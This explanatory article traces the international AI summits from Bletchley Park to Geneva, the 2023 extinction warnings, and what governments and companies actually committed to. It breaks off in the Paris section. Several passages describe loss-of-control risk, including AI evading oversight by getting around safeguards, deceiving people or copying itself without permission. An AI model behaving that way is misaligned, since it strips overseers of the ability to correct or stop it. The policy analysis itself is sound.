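# World leaders' calls for understanding AI's power and risks, and the AI summits

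## What is the AI summit process, and what warnings was it a response to?

The AI summits are international meetings on advanced artificial intelligence that governments have hosted since November 2023. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England. By its opening day, other countries had agreed to host the next ones (UK government, 2023). Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Geneva will host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Heads of state and government attend, along with ministers, company executives and researchers. The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host picks a theme and leads the drafting of a text, and the other governments decide whether to endorse it.

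The AI summits were a response to warnings made over a few months in 2023, when prominent AI researchers, and then the heads of AI companies, told the public that the technology might end in catastrophe. World leaders returned to those warnings after the AI incidents of summer 2026. Much of the case for worry is based on how developers build these systems.

### How developers build and test a frontier model

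A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are random at the start of training. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, and it predicts each next piece of a passage. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The model learns much of grammar and chemistry this way, without anyone programming in the rules or facts, because they help it predict text.

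Further training turns the raw model into a usable product. Developers show it examples of good answers, then give it tasks they can score, such as fixing a faulty program, and reinforce whatever led to high scores. The same method can teach a model to work as an agent, which uses tools like a web browser to carry out long jobs in many steps without a person approving each one.

Developers learn what a model can do largely by trying it. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities and tendencies, including whether it can cause serious harm. Testers might put the model in a practice computer network with planted weaknesses and see whether it can break in. They might ask biologists to judge how much its advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus, or give it a task and a rule that makes the task harder, then check whether it follows the rule. Some developers also set capability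 thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability that are supposed to trigger extra safeguards or a halt.

Even with all this, the makers cannot foresee everything a model will be able to do. They can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but that forecast is a poor guide to which particular skills it will gain. Researchers can interpret only fragments of a model's weights, so they cannot settle the question by reading them. Testing can show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into the practice network, but a model that fails the test may simply have had poor instructions or too little time.

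In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the capabilities of the most advanced AI models are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them.

### Misuse, loss of control and social harm

Leaders hear about three quite different kinds of risk, and a remedy for one may do little about the others.

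Misuse means using a model to do harm on purpose. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Bletchley signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Some experts can already do such things without AI, but the fear is that a capable model would let less skilled people do them too, and let skilled people work faster. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also filter what users type and restrict who gets access. These defences become much weaker if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

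Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm, because training reinforces behaviour that scores well, which sometimes differs a little from what the developers wanted. Specialists call the effort to close that gap alignment. In a chatbot the gap may produce only an odd answer, but an agent that can run programs, copy files and spend money could do things that people notice late and struggle to undo. The stakes are higher with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement, and with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields. People who take extinction seriously often have in mind a loss of control over such systems.

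AI systems can cause social harm even when they work as their sellers promised and their users break no law. Employers may replace workers faster than those workers can find other jobs. A few companies or governments may own the strongest models and gain power over everyone else that voters and courts cannot check. Automated decisions about housing or employment may repeat old biases. Laboratory tests of a model will reveal little about these problems, and most of the tools for dealing with them are familiar ones, such as labour law, taxation and competition policy.

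The categories can overlap in practice. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, investigators first have to work out whether somebody told it to.

### The warnings of 2023

The first of the warnings came on 22 March 2023, about a week after the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, but other AI research could continue. The signatories said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors, strict enough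 to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

The signatories asked lawmakers for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They also wanted institutions able to handle the economic and political disruption they expected.

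To justify these demands, the signatories argued that the burden of proof was on developers, who should proceed only once they had good grounds for confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. More powerful systems would require stronger grounds. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied that this point had arrived.

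Elon Musk signed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in AI. By August 2026 it had 31,810 signatures. Anyone could sign online, so the total is better evidence of the letter's reach than of expert opinion. No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, had done much of the groundwork on neural networks, the technique behind all current frontier models. On 1 May he announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, as DW reported in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He said Google had acted "very responsibly". His fears covered all three kinds of risk: "bad actors" who would be hard to stop, convincing fakes that would leave people unable to tell what was true, the loss of jobs, and machines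 more intelligent than their makers. He had once thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He made a narrower request than the March letter, asking that scientists not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

Alarm about AI was already common by then. *Heed the warning signs* (Christian Science Monitor, 2023) called it a popular pastime and named Musk and the linguist Noam Chomsky among those raising the alarm. Hinton was harder to dismiss because he had helped invent the technology and had just left a senior post to criticise it.

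The third and shortest warning was the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May. The signatories declared in a single sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it brief so that people who disagreed on much else could sign. They explained their purpose in a preamble that was more than twice as long as the statement, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

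Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of the three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More than a hundred AI professors also signed. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes that no one from Meta signed. The organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, so this list is the more reliable guide to who was worried.

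The statement contained no request for a pause, a law or a regulator. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the March letter, which would have obliged them to stop work, but they could sign this one without changing anything they did. This left heads of government in an awkward position, because the people who knew the technology best broadly agreed that the danger might be extreme but had no agreed view of what anyone should do about it. The statement also came with no evidence that a minister could examine, so its force depended on who had signed it.

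Eight days later, on 7 June, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the United Kingdom would host a summit on AI safety.

### The dispute over distant risks and present harms

Many researchers objected that talk of extinction drew leaders' attention away from harm that AI was already doing, through biased automated decisions, surveillance, fabricated images and the poorly paid labour behind the training data. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were prominent among them. The March letter cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, but they rejected how the letter used it. They argued that responsibility lay with the companies that build and deploy these systems, and that stories about runaway machines helped to hide this.

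The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the May statement was a marketing ploy. Some critics reasoned that a product that could end the world must be powerful, and that established companies might welcome strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. That suspicion fits the executives better than Hinton or the professors, most of whom had no model to sell. Even if some signatories had a commercial motive, that would not show that their warning was false.

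Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered the main objection to the Center's statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He argued that governments had to address both immediate risks, such as malicious use and misinformation, and the possibility that future systems would threaten human existence. He pointed out that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and wanted institutions in place before AI caught the world off guard in the same way. On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

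This reply is a good answer to the idea that a government must believe in one danger or the other. It is weaker against the practical complaint, because ministers have limited time and staff, and a two-day agenda has limited room. Much of the remaining disagreement is about when uncontrollable systems might arrive. If they are fifty years away, governments should deal with present harms first. But if Hinton was right to drop that estimate, waiting is very risky, because new regulators and reliable tests take years to build.

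The governments at Bletchley described fairness, privacy and bias as critically important, and also singled out frontier AI for particular concern. By the time of the Paris and New Delhi summits, the emphasis had shifted and extreme risks received little attention.

### Declarations, voluntary commitments, laws and treaties

News reports of the summits often speak of countries "signing" an "agreement", which can suggest more than has happened.

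A **declaration** is a text that governments endorse politically but that does not bind them in law, so no court or inspector enforces it. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU member states approved the Paris declaration as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument, four days before the summit opened. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, repeatedly describes the frameworks and guidelines it mentions as "voluntary and non-binding".

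A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise by a company or government with no legal penalty for breaking it, so the main consequence of breaking it is embarrassment. It can be more specific than a declaration. For example, a company might promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, and outsiders can then check whether it did.

A **law** binds the people and companies within a jurisdiction, and regulators or courts can punish those who break it. The EU's AI Act, which allows heavy fines, is the best-known AI law. A law can also apply to foreign companies that want to sell in the jurisdiction, but it gives a government little power over a lab that stays out of its market.

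A **treaty** is an agreement between states that binds them under international law, usually after each has ratified it. No world police force enforces treaties, and many allow a government to withdraw after giving notice. States comply largely because they expect the others to, so arms control treaties often include verification, which means ways for one party to check that another is complying.

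The summits have so far produced declarations and voluntary commitments. The March 2023 letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that governments would enforce if necessary, but a declaration can't provide verification or enforcement.

### The summits from 2023 to 2027

Governments can attend a summit without endorsing its statement, and can endorse it later, so counts of attending and endorsing states can differ. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). More than 90 countries attended the Paris summit, according to the same department's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025). Only 58 signed on the day, and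 the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The later total of 64 signatories in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* includes the EU and the African Union Commission, which are not states.

Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations as having joined the New Delhi Declaration by the summit's close. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, as IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

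The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the next summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its delegate for the event.

| Date | Host | Title | Endorsing states | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | 28, plus the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration |
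| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | 10, plus the EU (leaders); 27, plus the EU (ministers) | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India (Paris) | AI Action Summit | 58 on the day; later 64 signatories, including non-state bodies | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
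| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | 89 by 24 February, plus two international organisations | New Delhi Declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit | Still to come | Still to come |

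## What did governments agree at Bletchley Park and Seoul?

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should study the danger together. Six months later in Seoul, a slightly different group of governments described two kinds of severe risk and said they would work out what the limits should be. Sixteen companies also promised to set their own limits and to stop work on any model they could not keep within them. None of these promises was legally binding. The texts are easy to confuse because different groups agreed to each one, sometimes on the same day.

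### The invitation to China

Rishi Sunak invited the United States and China to Bletchley Park, and inviting China caused a row in his own party. About a week before the summit, his predecessor as prime minister, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there, as HuffPost UK reported in *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Other critics likened the government's stance to "appeasement", as Forrest and Devlin reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (2023).

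On 26 October the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted its invitation to the summit, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Sunak said the same day that he could not be 100% certain Chinese officials would come, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*. Dao Insights named the Chinese invitee as Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the sessions on the first day.

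China endorsed the declaration. In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that a serious strategy had to begin with "engaging all the world's leading AI powers", and that those who thought no agreement with China was possible had been wrong. He was right that a shared account of the risks would be worth much less without China, which had several strong AI developers. Truss had questioned whether China would keep its word, but the summit did little to test that, because the declaration contained almost no commitments that a government could break.

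### The Bletchley Declaration

British officials spent about two months preparing for the summit. They published its five objectives on 4 September and a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI on 25 October, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. The government announced the declaration on the first day, while the talks were still under way, so negotiators had presumably settled most of the wording beforehand.

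The Bletchley Declaration includes something for each group of countries. For developing countries, it has passages on the digital divide, help with building AI capacity and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Governments worried about burdening their companies got a reference to "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. Governments that disliked the idea of foreign rules could point to the repeated allowance for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration also has a passage on fairness, privacy and bias for campaigners against present harms.

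The governments traced the special risks of frontier AI to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for loss of control. They also expected frontier AI to amplify existing problems such as disinformation. Their strongest warning was of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the models' most significant capabilities.

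In that sentence, all the signatories, including the United States and China, publicly accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe by accident. But they wrote only of a potential for harm and did not estimate how likely it was or when it might happen. They did not use the word "extinction", which had been central to the *Statement on AI Risk* five months earlier. They also did not define "catastrophic". The wording covers both a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals for a week and the end of humanity, and governments would prepare for those two events very differently.

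The definition of frontier AI is also loose. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could cause similar harm. This definition can keep up with the technology, but an official could not use it to tell whether a particular model was covered, because the declaration gives no test score, computing threshold or list of dangerous abilities for deciding.

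The governments set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies in their own countries to deal with them. They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The text uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times, including in the central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. A government could therefore keep that promise without acting if it studied the risks and concluded that action was not appropriate.

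### Discussions on the first day

The discussions on 1 November were franker than the declaration. The summit held eight roundtables that day. Four were about risks, and four were about what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The chairs' notes, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), give the main points of each roundtable but do not attribute them to particular countries or companies.

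The group on misuse thought GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and expected that help to grow as models improved. Yi Zeng's group, which discussed sudden jumps in ability, pointed out that a developer who has released a model openly cannot withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a session devoted to loss of control. The participants judged that the models of 2023 were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, generally failed at long-range planning and could do little in the real world. They expected future models to improve in all these respects. They said it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially escape human oversight, but that the evidence was too weak to rule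 out an existential threat. They also raised the possibility of tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", while research caught up.

This was much closer to the open letter of March 2023 than anything in the declaration. The notes record only that the idea of a pause came up as something that might be suitable, which does not mean that any government supported one. They do show that officials at the summit had heard a reasonably complete version of the argument, including its main difficulty, which was how governments would stop "bad actors" from getting around the restrictions.

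Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the session on AI in society, where participants used "existential" in a different sense. They called current frontier AI an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The two sessions reflected the dispute over distant risks and present harms. The declaration covers both but did not resolve the dispute.

### The testing agreement on the second day

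On 2 November a smaller group of leaders met company executives and agreed a separate statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the government participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China was not part of the agreement, which Sunak described as one between "like-minded governments" and AI companies.

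China was outside the testing agreement, but its delegates may have taken part in other meetings on 2 November, the summit's second day. Ministers also held sessions that day on the next five years and on future collaboration, and the UK government's summaries of them, also titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), do not list who attended. The summaries therefore do not confirm the common claim that China attended the first day and was excluded from the second.

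Before the statement, Sunak said, only the companies that made new AI models had tested them for safety. Under the statement, governments would take a growing role in ensuring that outsiders tested the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests would cover abilities that threatened national security, public safety or society. Governments also planned to build up their own testing capacity, develop common methods and pass results to other countries where a model would be used. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, which it wanted ready to test the models due in 2024.

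The agreement on testing was considerably weaker than its publicity suggested. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In the statement itself, the participants only "recognised the importance" of working together on testing and acknowledged a list of principles. The companies did not commit in the statement to hand over any particular model by any particular date. The participants did not define what access testers should get, whether to the finished product alone or to versions without safeguards. They also did not specify what would happen if a model did badly, so a company would remain free to launch a model even if a government tester found something alarming the day before.

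By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to give Britain's institute early access had reportedly not done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Participants at Bletchley discussed stronger measures. The Chair's Summary lists eight "more ambitious" subjects for future summits. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Participants also suggested that, in some circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, with "gates" it had to pass before release. Governments might also test models early in training, or set standards for how often a system could fail or surprise its users. For critical infrastructure, participants discussed an infallible off-switch. The remaining subjects were open-source models, election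 interference and fair access to the benefits of AI.

The largest gap in the testing agreement was that a failed test had no consequence. The proposal for gates would have created a consequence, but the governments agreed only to return to the proposal later.

### Three texts from Seoul

At the Seoul summit, Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, co-chaired an online session for leaders on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person the next day. The summit produced three main texts.

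| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals; support for AI safety institutes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Each company to publish a safety framework, with thresholds and a promise to halt |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Two examples of severe risk; a plan to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit |

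The **Seoul Declaration** came from the same ten countries and the EU as the testing agreement at Bletchley. It is the most general of the three. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", which gave the economic case for AI the same weight as the danger. They called for governance frameworks that could work together across borders, and noted the companies' commitments but added no obligations to them.

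The annex, which the UK government published separately as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is more useful. In it, the leaders said they aimed to build an international network for the science of AI safety. Its members might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and build evaluations together. This would help because two institutes that test the same model by different methods can easily reach different conclusions, and a government that receives both has no good way to choose between them.

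The **Seoul Ministerial Statement** had far more signatories and went into more detail. Its signatories were close to Bletchley's, but without Brazil, China and Ireland, and with the addition of Mexico and New Zealand. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that China attended in person and took part in that day's safety discussions. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) notes that China was not part of the agreement, but neither source gives a reason.

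Ministers replaced Bletchley's "catastrophic" with "severe" and gave two examples. A model might meaningfully help people outside government to develop, make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. These examples are specific enough to test, unlike "issues of control". Testers can give a model the chance to copy itself to another computer, for example, and see what it does.

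The ministers' main promise was to work with companies, universities and civil society to identify the level at which a frontier model's risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", meaning without safeguards good enough to reduce it. To share such a threshold, governments would have to agree on which ability was dangerous, how to measure it and how much of it was too much. The UK government's press release described this as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had written, more cautiously, of an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They could therefore fulfil the promise by producing proposals, even if no government adopted them.

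### What the companies promised, clause by clause

The **Frontier AI Safety Commitments** are the most specific text from either summit. Of the 16 original signatories, nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The rest were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. China's government did not join the ministerial statement, even though Chinese companies signed the commitments.

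Each company committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit, explaining how it will identify dangerous abilities and what it will do about them. The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as hiring people to attack their models, protecting unreleased weights from theft and labelling AI-generated images and sound. The eight numbered clauses in AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), set out what the frameworks should involve and how the companies should act.

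Under **Clause I**, companies will assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The qualification matters because staff may use a model, or thieves may steal it, long before the public sees it. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) addresses this part of the clause and lists details a company could disclose, including the location and ownership of its computing clusters and how many weeks its testers will have.

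Under clause II, each company decides the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Home governments may contribute to that decision "as appropriate". The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples and check how close its models are to crossing them. According to a closing note, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

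**Clause III** requires the company to explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights.

In Clause IV, which attracted the most attention, companies promise to set out what they intend to do if a model reaches a risk threshold, and to continue developing or deploying it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no available safeguards would be enough.

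Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. During training, its testers find that the new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds filters and has the testers try again. If they still get the instructions, and no better safeguard is available, the company has promised to stop developing the model and not to release it. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described a weaker promise, speaking only of thresholds beyond which companies would not release their models.

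The UK government's *Emerging processes frontier AI safety*, a paper prepared for Bletchley, had already described companies setting thresholds in advance and being ready to pause if their safeguards were not in place. The Seoul commitment resembles the pause that the open letter of March 2023 had demanded, but without the joint halt or the outside verification. Each company agreed to halt by itself if its own tests showed that its model had crossed the threshold it had set, and if it judged its safeguards inadequate. At each step, a company under commercial pressure has a reason to reach the conclusion that lets it continue.

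A company can also move the threshold. The commitments allow its approach to "evolve", provided that it explains the change publicly. Some flexibility is sensible, because early thresholds may be badly chosen. But a company that discovers it is about to cross a threshold could raise it, publish its reasons and still comply with the wording.

The remaining clauses are meant to make the first four work. In **clause V**, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk. In **clause VI**, they promise to follow the earlier clauses and to assign roles and enough resources internally to do so. **Clause VII** requires them to report publicly on all of this, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share some of the withheld detail with trusted bodies such as their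 home governments. **Clause VIII** calls for an explanation of "how, if at all," outsiders take part in judging companies' risks and compliance, so a company could satisfy it by reporting that none do.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the commitments as nearly the best one could hope for short of all the companies adopting a particular policy. Its author still worried that a company could publish a basically meaningless framework without anyone noticing. The author also regretted that the companies had promised nothing about internal deployment, meaning a lab's use of its own models for its own work. That omission is serious because a lab that uses a powerful model to help build the next one takes on the risk associated with recursive self-improvement, even if it releases nothing. Clause IV would stop the company from developing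 a dangerous model further, but it does not clearly stop staff from using the version they already have.

### Did the agreement depend on vagueness?

The best evidence that the summits achieved something is how quickly their language became more specific. In November 2023 governments said only that there might be problems of control. By May 2024 ministers from 27 countries had described particular behaviours, such as deception and self-copying, that might signal such a problem. The companies had adopted almost the same definition of frontier AI as the governments, so the two sides were at least discussing the same set of models. Bletchley also led to an international scientific report under Yoshua Bengio. By the Seoul summit, the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed Britain in setting up safety institutes. An agreement without penalties can still be useful if it gives officials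 a reason to hire people and build tests.

People who use the same word may still disagree about the risk, as the statements from the companies' supporters in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* show. Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, welcomed the commitments as "red lines" for dangerous development. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, endorsed the same eight clauses, but he praised the industry's growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias, and advised putting effort into the risks "most likely to create problems". Yi Zeng said thresholds also had to be compatible across companies and countries. If every company chooses its own, one lab may continue with a model that another would have stopped.

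Bengio also welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve developers went on to write and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its promises.

The vagueness seems a fair compromise for a first declaration among countries that had never discussed the subject together. Nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew how to measure most of these dangers well, and a precise threshold based on a poor test could have given false reassurance for years. Demanding binding rules would probably also have lost some of the signatories, quite possibly including China or the United States.

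That defence applies better to the missing numbers than to the missing decisions. Governments did not need mature science to agree that someone other than the developer should decide whether a model had passed its tests, or that a failed test should delay a release. Participants at Bletchley had already suggested versions of such a delay. Six months later, governments welcomed commitments under which the developer chooses the limit, runs the tests and decides whether to stop.

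## Why did the Paris and New Delhi summits give less room to extreme risks?

At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU hoped to have proposals on severe AI risk ready for the next summit. The leaders' joint statement from that next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained nothing about severe risk. A year later, the New Delhi declaration did not contain the word "risk".

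The most likely reason is that each host chooses its summit's theme, and both France and India wanted to attract investment and get more people using AI. The new US administration was openly hostile to the earlier safety agenda, but its hostility probably affected the New Delhi text more than the Paris one. Many poorer countries wanted better access to AI, which helps to explain what governments added to the texts but not what they dropped.

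### The Paris statement

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part. According to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI rather than caution. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries.

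The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet has six priorities, including reducing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. It also announces that some of the participants launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, including China and India, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission, which explains why some news reports gave a total of 60.

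The statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They also promised to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which would cover disinformation and convincing fakes. The statement mentions no other specific risk, such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and does not mention the thresholds that ministers had discussed at Seoul.

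The signatories praised the earlier summits and listed safety among the questions for "global reflection", so CSIS went a little too far in concluding that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the signatories treated safety as something that other meetings had dealt with.

The leaders had access to a scientific account of the dangers. On 29 January, less than two weeks before the summit, Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts had published the first *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned after Bletchley. The statement does not mention it. Bengio presented the findings at side events, some of which were about loss of human control, while the leaders discussed other topics in the main hall.

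### J.D. Vance's speech

The US vice president, J.D. Vance, spoke on the second day. He said that his subject was "AI opportunity" and that safety had been the title of an earlier conference. He later said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* put at the top of its report.

Vance made four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and other countries should choose the United States as their partner. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship. He also said the administration would pursue "a pro-worker growth path", because AI would make people more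 productive and would "never replace human beings".

Vance spent much of the speech complaining about Europe. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and its privacy law, the GDPR, which he said burdened small firms with endless compliance costs. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. He did not stay for the next speech, by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, or for Macron's closing address.

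Vance's speech broke clearly with the previous administration, whose vice president, Kamala Harris, had spoken at the time of the Bletchley summit. The Journal noted that Vance referred to her speech derisively. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed his rejection of "risk-averse" regulation and credited him with changing the global debate.

Vance's best argument was that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", a worry critics of the 2023 extinction statement had also raised. This concern is a good reason to write rules that apply only to the few developers with the most capable models, but it isn't evidence that those models are safe.

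### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

Neither government explained itself at first, and the two appear to have refused for different reasons.

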